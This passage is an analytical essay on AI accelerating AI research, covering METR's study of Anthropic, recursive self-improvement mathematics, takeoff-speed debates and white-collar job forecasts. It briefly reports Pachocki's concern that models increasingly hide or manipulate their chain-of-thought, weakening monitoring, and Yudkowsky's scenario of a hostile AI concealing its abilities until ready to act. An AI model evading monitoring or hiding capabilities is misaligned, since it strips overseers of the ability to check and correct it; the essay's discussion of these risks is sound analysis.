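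OpenAI's figure of three days of agent work for every day of human work (3.1 in mid-August 2026) also needs careful reading. The agents' total was below the humans' until June, but the figure measures running time, counting every eight hours as a day. An agent that spends eight hours failing to find a bug counts as much as one that finds it, so the agents may be accomplishing much more or much less than three times what the researchers do.

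OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it also wants to work under human supervision. So even if OpenAI meets that deadline, it won't necessarily have achieved full self-improvement in Anthropic's sense.

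Code is an input to research, and having eight times as much of it doesn't make research eight times as fast. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. This didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it is unlikely to have assigned anyone to do it.

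Speeding up one part of a process also helps only until the other parts hold it back, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The work now takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, of the time it used to, so the team is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if writing code took no time, the team would only be twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, as people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so AI agents can't explain the whole increase.

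The models' own rate of improvement is more informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures it using the company's internal data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

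A doubling is much less than the eightfold rise in code would suggest, but more than Anthropic had told the public. In August the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

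Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR also said that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. But METR doesn't seem to have sought this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

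Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is hard to see from outside, because it is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Judging by the released models alone, someone could argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. If the fastest progress happens on models that only the companies can use, the public will see it later and in larger steps.

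### Forecasts and alarms

In May 2026, six months before METR published its study, Clark forecast at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%. He called this a reluctant view and said that he didn't know how to wrap his head around it. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he presumably knew a good deal that he couldn't publish, but he based his argument mainly on public evidence.

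Much of the evidence comes from tests of the separate skills that AI research requires. In one, an AI must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another, an AI must improve a small, partly trained language model. The best systems scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human experts had made. Clark concluded that AI could automate perhaps all of the engineering in AI development, but that it was unclear how much of the research it could do. He gave 2027 a lower chance because he thought the research still needed some creativity.

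Unlike most forecasters in this debate, Clark has said what would count as failure. If no model can do this by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. But his 60% is the chance that a model can do this by then, not of an intelligence explosion, which he described to Axios as AI suddenly improving at blinding speed. A model might train a successor that was only slightly better, and take as long to do it as people do now.

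If the loop did run many times, small faults could build up. Clark gives the example of a method for keeping AI aligned that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. Its accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. This assumes that nobody, human or AI, corrects the errors, but correcting them gets harder as the generations come faster.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work and might be one to two years away from building the next generation by itself. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. METR's study broadly supports both the acceleration and his explanation for it, but it compares the recent pace with the period before October 2025, so it doesn't isolate the change since the summer. Amodei wanted companies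 to slow down, but he said progress would seem fast even if they did.

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* appeared the same month, on the same day as OpenAI's report on its research, a day that the programmer Willison (2026) called "RSI day at OpenAI". Pachocki's alarm is partly about speed and partly about whether people will be able to tell what the models are doing. OpenAI's main way of checking is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company avoids training the model on this text, so that training doesn't directly reward it for hiding anything there. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

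So AI is taking over more of the research while its makers' best way to check on it is getting weaker. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Yet he also writes that OpenAI is directing its research toward self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The best argument he can find for building much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

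Pachocki's warning and Altman's reassurance come from the same company. Pachocki cites three priorities that he and Altman had recently set out together: getting through the next period of AI progress, delivering the benefits of science and growth, and giving everyone a personal AGI. He writes only about the first because he considers it by far the most urgent, while much of *The Gentle Singularity* is about the benefits.

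That explains some of the difference in tone, but not all of it. In his essay, Altman assumes people can adapt as they go, so preparing beforehand doesn't matter much. Pachocki thinks preparation does matter, because the next few years may bring jumps in AI ability at least as large as those of the past three, and people would have to understand each new system while it was already helping to build the next.

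## Whether progress stays smooth when AI speeds up AI research

Much of Altman's case for a gradual singularity depends on technological progress following an exponential curve. Technological progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve." That description is correct for an exponential, but it may stop being correct for AI progress once AI does enough of the research to change how fast AI improves.

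### The view from any point on an exponential

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a speed proportional to its size. Its value at time t is x(t) = x₀e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting value and g is the growth rate. Dividing the value s years from now by the value now gives x(t+s)/x(t) = e^(gs), which doesn't depend on t. So the quantity grows by the same factor over any period of s years, no matter when the period starts.

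Suppose AI's abilities double every year, and a graph shows this year's level as one inch high. The level ten years from now would be about 85 feet high, while the level ten years ago would be a thousandth of an inch, too low to see. Redrawing the graph five years later, with that year's level at one inch, would produce the same picture.

This gives Altman's view some support, because an alarming outlook would then not be evidence that anything new is about to happen. AI's abilities would grow by the same factor in the five years after 2025 as they did in the five ordinary years before.

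But whether progress is exponential depends on what the graph measures. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength have risen exponentially over the same years, because an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of those odds. Altman himself has said that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it. On that scale, exponential growth in spending produces a straight line, which is equally steep looking forward and looking back.

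### When better AI speeds up the next improvement

A simple equation models how AI speeds up AI research: dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε). Here x is AI's ability, dx/dt is how fast it rises, and a represents all other contributions, such as computing power and human researchers, which the equation holds constant. The number ε (epsilon) measures how strongly today's AI speeds up the development of better AI.

When ε = 0, the equation gives ordinary exponential growth. When ε is negative, better AI still helps, but not enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When ε is positive, the help more than makes up for the difficulty, and each doubling takes less time. The time needed to go from x to 2x is (1 − 2^(−ε)) / (aε·x^ε), so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before.

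The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes 12 months.

| Level reached | ε = −0.5 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 8 times | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 16 times | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 32 times | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 135 | 60 | 34 |

In the last column, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, at which point the curve becomes vertical.

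Altman's sentence was true because an exponential grows by the same factor every year, which no longer happens in the last column. There, AI's abilities double in the first year, rise almost threefold in the second, and rise nearly twelvefold in the third. At month 24, the past year is therefore a poor guide to the next, and a falsely reassuring one, because it suggests much slower progress than is coming.

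The curve is still smooth, with no jump or corner before month 41, so Altman's phrase "one smooth curve" would describe it accurately.

### Why the line never becomes vertical

Probably nobody who works on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual explanation is that AI will approach some ceiling, perhaps in the hardware or the training data. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* offers another explanation, which could apply much earlier. The equation assumes that every tiny improvement in AI immediately helps with the next, but a better AI system cannot help until somebody has designed, trained and deployed it.

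The paper calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the "generation time". Feedback between a microphone and a speaker works the same way. The volume rises in steps because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. If they were 30 metres apart, each step would last about a tenth of a second.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. A vertical asymptote requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, shrink fast enough, because they add up to two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, don't, because their sum grows without limit.

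In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the researchers are AIs running on computers whose speed doubles in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. But real cycles of improvement include steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten much. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines may take decades to develop, and a better way of training large models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains from doing only that would probably run out soon.

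Suppose each cycle in the worked example doubles AI's abilities and no cycle can take less than three months. The first five doublings take as long as before. After that, AI's abilities double every three months, or grow 16-fold a year. At month 41, when the equation gave infinity, they would be about 170 times their starting level, compared with about 11 times without feedback.

Growth of 16-fold a year is exponential, so Altman's sentence becomes true again for people already living with the faster rate, but not for those who live through the change from one rate to the other. The Forethought paper suggests that an intelligence explosion could begin with exponential growth at the speed of human research, accelerate, return to exponential growth at machine speed, and then level off.

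The three-month minimum has to apply to the length of each cycle, not to the doubling time. If each cycle multiplied AI's abilities by more than the last (say by 2, then 4, then 16), the doubling time would shrink toward zero even if every cycle still took three months. Growth would then outpace any exponential, though the minimum cycle length would keep abilities from becoming infinite in a finite time. The minimum holds growth to a steady 16-fold a year only if each cycle no more than doubles AI's abilities.

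### "Slow" takeoff and the economy

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is the best-known definition of the term, and it allows for growth that almost anyone else would call explosive.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. That is nearly 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years in which the economy grows more than six times as fast as it does today, and it can double in a single year soon afterwards.

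Christiano argues, partly from common sense, that if people can build something remarkable, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have been very useful. A slower takeoff therefore means larger effects before superintelligence arrives, since weaker systems will have transformed the economy by then. In a fast takeoff, those systems matter little until somebody builds the decisive one.

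A slow takeoff gives people warning, because they can test AI that is slightly less capable than a human and governments can see what is coming. It is compatible with Altman's continuous curve, but it also brings the upheaval forward, so it is not a reason to expect calm years. Even Christiano, who thought a slow takeoff more likely, put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, debated this with Christiano in 2021. He accepted that progress may look gradual afterwards to someone who knows which quantity to plot, but objected that it may not look gradual at the time in anything people care about. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on a benchmark,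 but the same tripling from 66 to 200 transforms society.

The example weakens Altman's argument even if progress is exponential. Equal proportional gains feel alike only if their effects are alike, and the effects may depend on whether AI passes a threshold, such as doing research without help. Yudkowsky thought such thresholds were common. The steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and would take an easy tenfold gain as soon as they could. This answers the analogy well, but it assumes the companies can see where the easy gains are.

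Yudkowsky also doubted that economic growth would give any warning. He expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but a dangerous AI doesn't need their approval. An AI with hostile aims might also hide its abilities until it was ready to act.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most directly about self-improvement. Yudkowsky asked why minds that think a million times faster than ours would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. So far he has been right, since AI now speeds up research at Anthropic and OpenAI while people still direct the work. But this doesn't tell us how long the mediocre stage will last.

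### How fast task lengths are doubling

The most widely cited evidence on whether AI progress is smooth is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes such tasks in much less than two hours. The model can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because most of the tasks tested are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

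The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to roughly four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These three doubling times correspond to yearly growth of a little over threefold, eightfold and tenfold.

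An ε above zero would produce shrinking doubling times, but the pattern doesn't fit a strong feedback loop. In Anthropic's examples, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for another a year after that. The horizon therefore doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. With ε at 0.5, the doubling time would have become about 13 times shorter over those two years, but judging by these three models, it got longer.

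The time-horizon scale may be part of the explanation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In the first of Anthropic's two years, models moved through this easier range, so that year's growth probably looks more impressive than it was.

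The latest fall in the doubling time, from about 4 months to 3.6, is too small to be strong evidence of acceleration. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is reassuring about the overall trend, but the latest fall is also only about 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

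METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, the kind of curve that becomes vertical. This supports Altman's description of the past. But AI did little AI research in those years, so the comparison provides very little evidence about whether progress will stay smooth when AI speeds up that research.

The trend may also exaggerate how much AI can do outside a test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did badly on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.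 At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to equate a one-week horizon with a week of ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because AI might speed up its own development mainly through work that a computer can check. AI could then improve faster on benchmarks than in most of the economy, at least for a while. The horizon could also become infinite without AI becoming infinitely intelligent, since an infinite horizon would only mean that AI could do this kind of task at any length without failing.

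### Whether the loop is strong enough

The most direct attempt to estimate the feedback is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who ask what would happen if AI companies stopped adding computing power and staff. Progress would accelerate on its own if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency sped up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%, which is the same condition as ε above zero. If the speed-up were less than 1%, progress would slow down over time.

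Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable of helping to find it. Economists have studied the first effect in industries from farming to semiconductors and found it much too weak to sustain acceleration, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Sustained acceleration in AI therefore depends on the second effect being strong enough to compensate.

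Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%, and rising, so ε was probably still below zero in September 2026. The true figure may have been even lower than 9%, because the estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are often too high.

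This is consistent with the fast progress of recent years. AI can improve exponentially, or even accelerate, with ε below zero if computing power and research staff grow fast enough to compensate. That growth raises a in the equation. Money, electricity and chips limit how long a can keep rising, whereas a loop with ε above zero would keep accelerating without more of them, at least for a time.

In newer evidence, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If each had contributed half of the old pace, and AI sped up only the methods, they would have to improve three times as fast to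 double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times.

Cotra adds an allowance for the easy ideas that the faster pace has already used up, and arrives at a speedup of about ten times. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. If the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

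The same arithmetic can support a forecast of more gradual progress. If it takes ten times the labor to double the pace, limited computing power and harder problems are offsetting most of the added labor. Doubling the pace again would take another large multiplication of labor, and it is uncertain whether AI's next improvements will provide it. The acceleration may also be smaller than METR's headline figure. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's data fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A single jump makes the curve less smooth, but it isn't evidence of a feedback loop that keeps accelerating progress.

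Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could automate AI research, argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the METR study is strong evidence that full automation will arrive sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. More capable AI is adding much more research labor than Davidson had expected, and that labor has sped up progress without a matching acceleration in computing power. This counts against economists who thought a shortage of experiments would prevent any such gain. But the shortage could still take effect later, and Davidson is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating. Even if it didn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doubts the world could handle that.

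METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. No measurement made today can settle the question, because ε can rise as AI takes over more of the research and fall again when chips or data run short. Even successive monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% wouldn't show that the curve would become vertical, because a curve that never does can begin in the same way.

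On present evidence, progress will most likely accelerate for a period and then settle into a faster exponential, if there is enough computing power. The change would be mathematically continuous, but people would have no earlier experience of the new speed to rely on.

### Altman's own exception

Altman conceded that the rate of progress would change if researchers did a decade's work in a year or a month, which is 10 or 120 times as fast. If AI's abilities now doubled every year, they would double about every five weeks at 10 times the speed and about every three days at 120 times. To reach the faster rate, companies would have to design, train and test new models in days, or make enormous gains with each one. A tenfold speed-up is easier to imagine, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as dangerous even if progress otherwise follows the same curve.

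The concession is hard to reconcile with Altman's sentence about the curve. An exponential has one growth rate, so if the rate changes, future progress will no longer look like past progress. Altman can hold both views only if the rate doesn't change, or if "one smooth curve" means only that there will be no sudden break. If he means the latter, the sentence is probably true, but it gives people no reason to expect the coming years to resemble the past ones.

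Altman may not have regarded the change as remote. In the pseudonymous January 2026 essay *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, prinz (2026) argues that when Altman wrote "the takeoff has started" he meant that OpenAI had begun to automate AI research with its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI released Codex less than four weeks before Altman's essay appeared, and had added self-improvement to the risks it tracks the month before that release. prinz also notes that OpenAI's targets of September 2026 for an AI research intern and March 2028 for a full AI researcher fall 18 months and three years after March 2025, and infers that the project began then. This evidence is circumstantial, and Altman's essay doesn't mention Codex by name. But Altman does write that nothing about advanced AI may be as significant as its use to speed up AI research, so he was already hoping to accelerate progress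 when he described it as a smooth curve in the essay's most reassuring sentence.

Altman has since said that "it's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought." He was speaking in India at Express Adda, a series of public conversations, where Anant Goenka asked him about the resignation of Anthropic's safety chief. Altman replied that the world was not prepared for the models that were coming soon, according to *Sam Altman: 'The World Is Not Prepared' for What's Coming in AI*. He presumably had a slower takeoff in mind when he wrote that it would probably be manageable, though a faster one could be too.

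## White-collar jobs: the forecasts, the retreat and the data

Whether a faster takeoff would be manageable depends a good deal on what happens to jobs. The effect on jobs is also the easiest part of the disagreement to check, because governments count the unemployed every month and Amodei gave numbers and dates in his warning.

### The forecasts

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields like technology, finance, law and consulting, and raise US unemployment to 10–20%. In one scenario he described, a fifth of people have no job even though scientists cure cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year and the budget balances.

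Amodei repeated the jobs figure in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos (Fortune, 2026) and in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay's wording is milder. Amodei wrote that AI will "disrupt" half of these jobs, which can mean changing them without eliminating them, whereas "wipe out" was Axios' paraphrase of the interview. In the same sentence, which Axios quoted, he wrote that AI may be "more capable than everyone" in one to two years. So he thinks AI may be able to do the work some years before employers have finished replacing the workers. Ojha explains in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* that Amodei chose a range of one to five years, and only entry-level jobs, because he expected many companies to move cautiously.

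Amodei's forecast was about entry-level white-collar jobs, but people often misquote it as half of all white-collar jobs. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) makes this mistake. If one office job in five were entry-level (a number chosen only for illustration), the forecast would mean losing a tenth of office jobs, not half. Some reports also make Amodei sound more certain than he was. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) reports him as saying that up to half of the entry-level jobs "will dissolve", where Axios had written "could".

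Altman's warnings in 2025 were vaguer. He said on his brother Jack's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", but also that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he didn't believe they would ever run out. In February 2026, at a summit in India, he said he expected the effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he added that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

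Suleyman set the shortest deadline. The writer Cal Newport quotes him predicting in February 2026 that AI would reach "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months. He was forecasting what AI would be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Okemwa reported that Suleyman later retreated to saying that AI would take over mundane tasks. His original deadline doesn't run out until August 2027.

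### Ten to 27 million more people out of work

In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0%, with 6.9 million people unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, at 170.7 million in October. It shrank by 178,000 in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), which leaves about 170.5 million. Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment would therefore mean 17.1 million to 34.1 million unemployed people, about 10 million to 27 million more than in November.

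In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework with three scenarios, in which unemployment is about 5%, about 10%, or above any historical peak. The table compares the first two with Amodei's range and three past peaks, all applied to today's labor force.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | More than in November 2026 | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 6.9 million | – | November 2026 |
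| 5% | 8.5 million | 1.6 million | Anthropic's mildest scenario |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 10.2 million | Low end of Amodei's range; Anthropic's middle scenario; October 2009 |
| 14.8% | 25.2 million | 18.3 million | April 2020 |
| 20% | 34.1 million | 27.2 million | High end of Amodei's range |
| 25% | 42.6 million | 35.7 million | 1933 (approximate) |

Amodei's range for unemployment runs from its level in the worst month after the financial crisis to one the US hasn't had since the 1930s. In 1933, the US had no federal unemployment insurance. After the 2009 peak, unemployment took about six years to fall back to 5%. The April 2020 peak was higher but much shorter, because most of the unemployed were on temporary layoff and expected to be called back.

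By Anthropic's own account, even 10% unemployment, the low end of its chief executive's range, would be bad to live through. The company wrote that the headline numbers look normal at 5%, but at 10% it expects some careers to end early and job searches to stretch from months into years. It calls disruption at that level "a fact of life for tens of millions of American families". Most people would still have work, but nine in ten American workers also had jobs in late 2009, and few people remember that year as normal.

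Economic growth is the best reason to think high unemployment might be easier to handle this time. The economy had shrunk before unemployment peaked in 1933 and 2009, whereas in Amodei's scenario it grows by 10% a year, fast enough to double in a little over seven years. Altman is counting on growth like that to pay for new policies, and Anthropic has suggested some. For 5% unemployment, it proposes investment accounts for every American, funded partly with shares in AI companies. At 10%, it would lengthen unemployment benefits and support rules that slow the replacement of workers. For the worst scenario, it mentions universal basic income as a possibility but says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies. Anthropic gives no probabilities for these scenarios and says it can't confidently forecast AI's abilities even a few years ahead.

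Amodei's forecast of job losses does not easily account for the upper end of his unemployment forecast. If AI removed half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and nobody who lost one found another, adding 10 million people to the unemployed would require about 20 million such jobs to begin with, or 12% of the labor force. Adding 27 million would require 54 million, nearly a third of the labor force. Twenty million is conceivable but 54 million is not, so 20% unemployment would require the losses to spread to senior staff, or to the shops and restaurants where office workers spend their pay.

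Nineteen months of the five years in Amodei's original forecast have passed, and unemployment hasn't risen. The number of unemployed would have to grow by roughly 240,000 a month from now on for the rate to reach 10% by May 2030, and by nearly 650,000 a month for it to reach 20%.

### What they took back in 2026

On 5 May 2026 Amodei shared a stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he sounded more hopeful than before. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which expands to fill their working day and makes them about ten times as productive. He added almost at once that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, and that straining a system more than usual could cause "big disruption".

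Altman went further on 26 May, when he told Matt Comyn, who runs the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and was "delighted to be wrong". He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then. He had also tried handing his email and Slack messages to AI, but had gone back to answering them himself because he cared about dealing with people. He said this had persuaded him that the future of jobs would probably look very different from what he and others had thought. This is weak evidence, since a chief executive's correspondence is much more personal than most office work. Altman also said that the risk might still come true.

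Rogelberg's report that both men were admitting they had been wrong is fair to Altman but not to Amodei. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be intrinsic to a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. In a footnote he warned that AI's pace may overwhelm the mechanism he had relied on in May. The essay neither repeats nor withdraws the 10–20% figure. He seems to have kept his forecast while adding a hopeful possibility to it.

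The clearest dissent came from inside his own company. In January, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasted his warning with Anthropic's study of 2 million Claude conversations. In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in a long essay on X that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. He found that unemployment had not worsened among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, compared with people in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, quotes McCrory's forecast of AI's effect: "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now".

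McCrory thinks AI hasn't yet moved the US labour market because it is still very uneven and makes skilled people more useful instead of replacing them. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) summarizes his evidence. People who know their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. After six months of use, people are more likely to treat Claude as a thought partner, and their conversations with it go better. McCrory argues that if AI were good enough on its own, the user's experience wouldn't matter.

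The two Anthropic forecasts can both be right, because McCrory's ends in July 2027 and Amodei's runs until 2030, or early 2031 if counted from January 2026. McCrory also allows that standard economic models permit something like a singularity if AI automates innovation itself. They differ more about what AI is. Amodei fears a general substitute for human labor, while McCrory describes a tool that works best when experts use it. Amodei may be describing the future and McCrory the present, but then one of them would have to explain when and why the tool becomes a substitute.

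In August Altman returned to the subject in an interview with the podcaster David Senra, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) translated into Chinese. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly. He now said he had been wrong about the speed, because people go on buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in familiar ways. He was rather glad of it, since this inertia would make the transition slower and smoother. What he took back was a forecast about employers and customers, and he still called AI one of the most incredible technologies people had ever invented. (Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that year, which may have affected the tone.)

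### How a job can survive losing most of its tasks

Amodei's example of the remaining 10% combines Amdahl's law with the Jevons paradox. By Amdahl's law, automating 90% of a job can speed up the whole job at most tenfold, because a person still has to do the rest. One lawyer could do the work of ten. Whether the other nine lose their jobs depends on how much more legal work clients want.

The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that as steam engines became more efficient, total coal consumption rose. Engines needed less coal for each job, but power became so much cheaper that people found many more uses for it. The same could happen in office work if, for example, cheaper legal advice attracted so many new clients that law firms hired more people.

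The effect on employment depends on how strongly purchases respond to price, which is measured by the price elasticity of demand, η (eta). Suppose each worker becomes A times as productive and the price falls in the same proportion. If η is constant, employment changes by a factor of A^(η − 1). With A at 10 and η at 1, purchases rise tenfold and employment stays the same. With η at 1.5, employment roughly triples, and with η at 0.5 it falls by about two-thirds. The effect will therefore differ between professions. People might buy far more legal advice or software if it were cheap, but a company needs only one annual audit, however little audits cost. The price may also fall by less than assumed here if firms keep some of the savings as profit.

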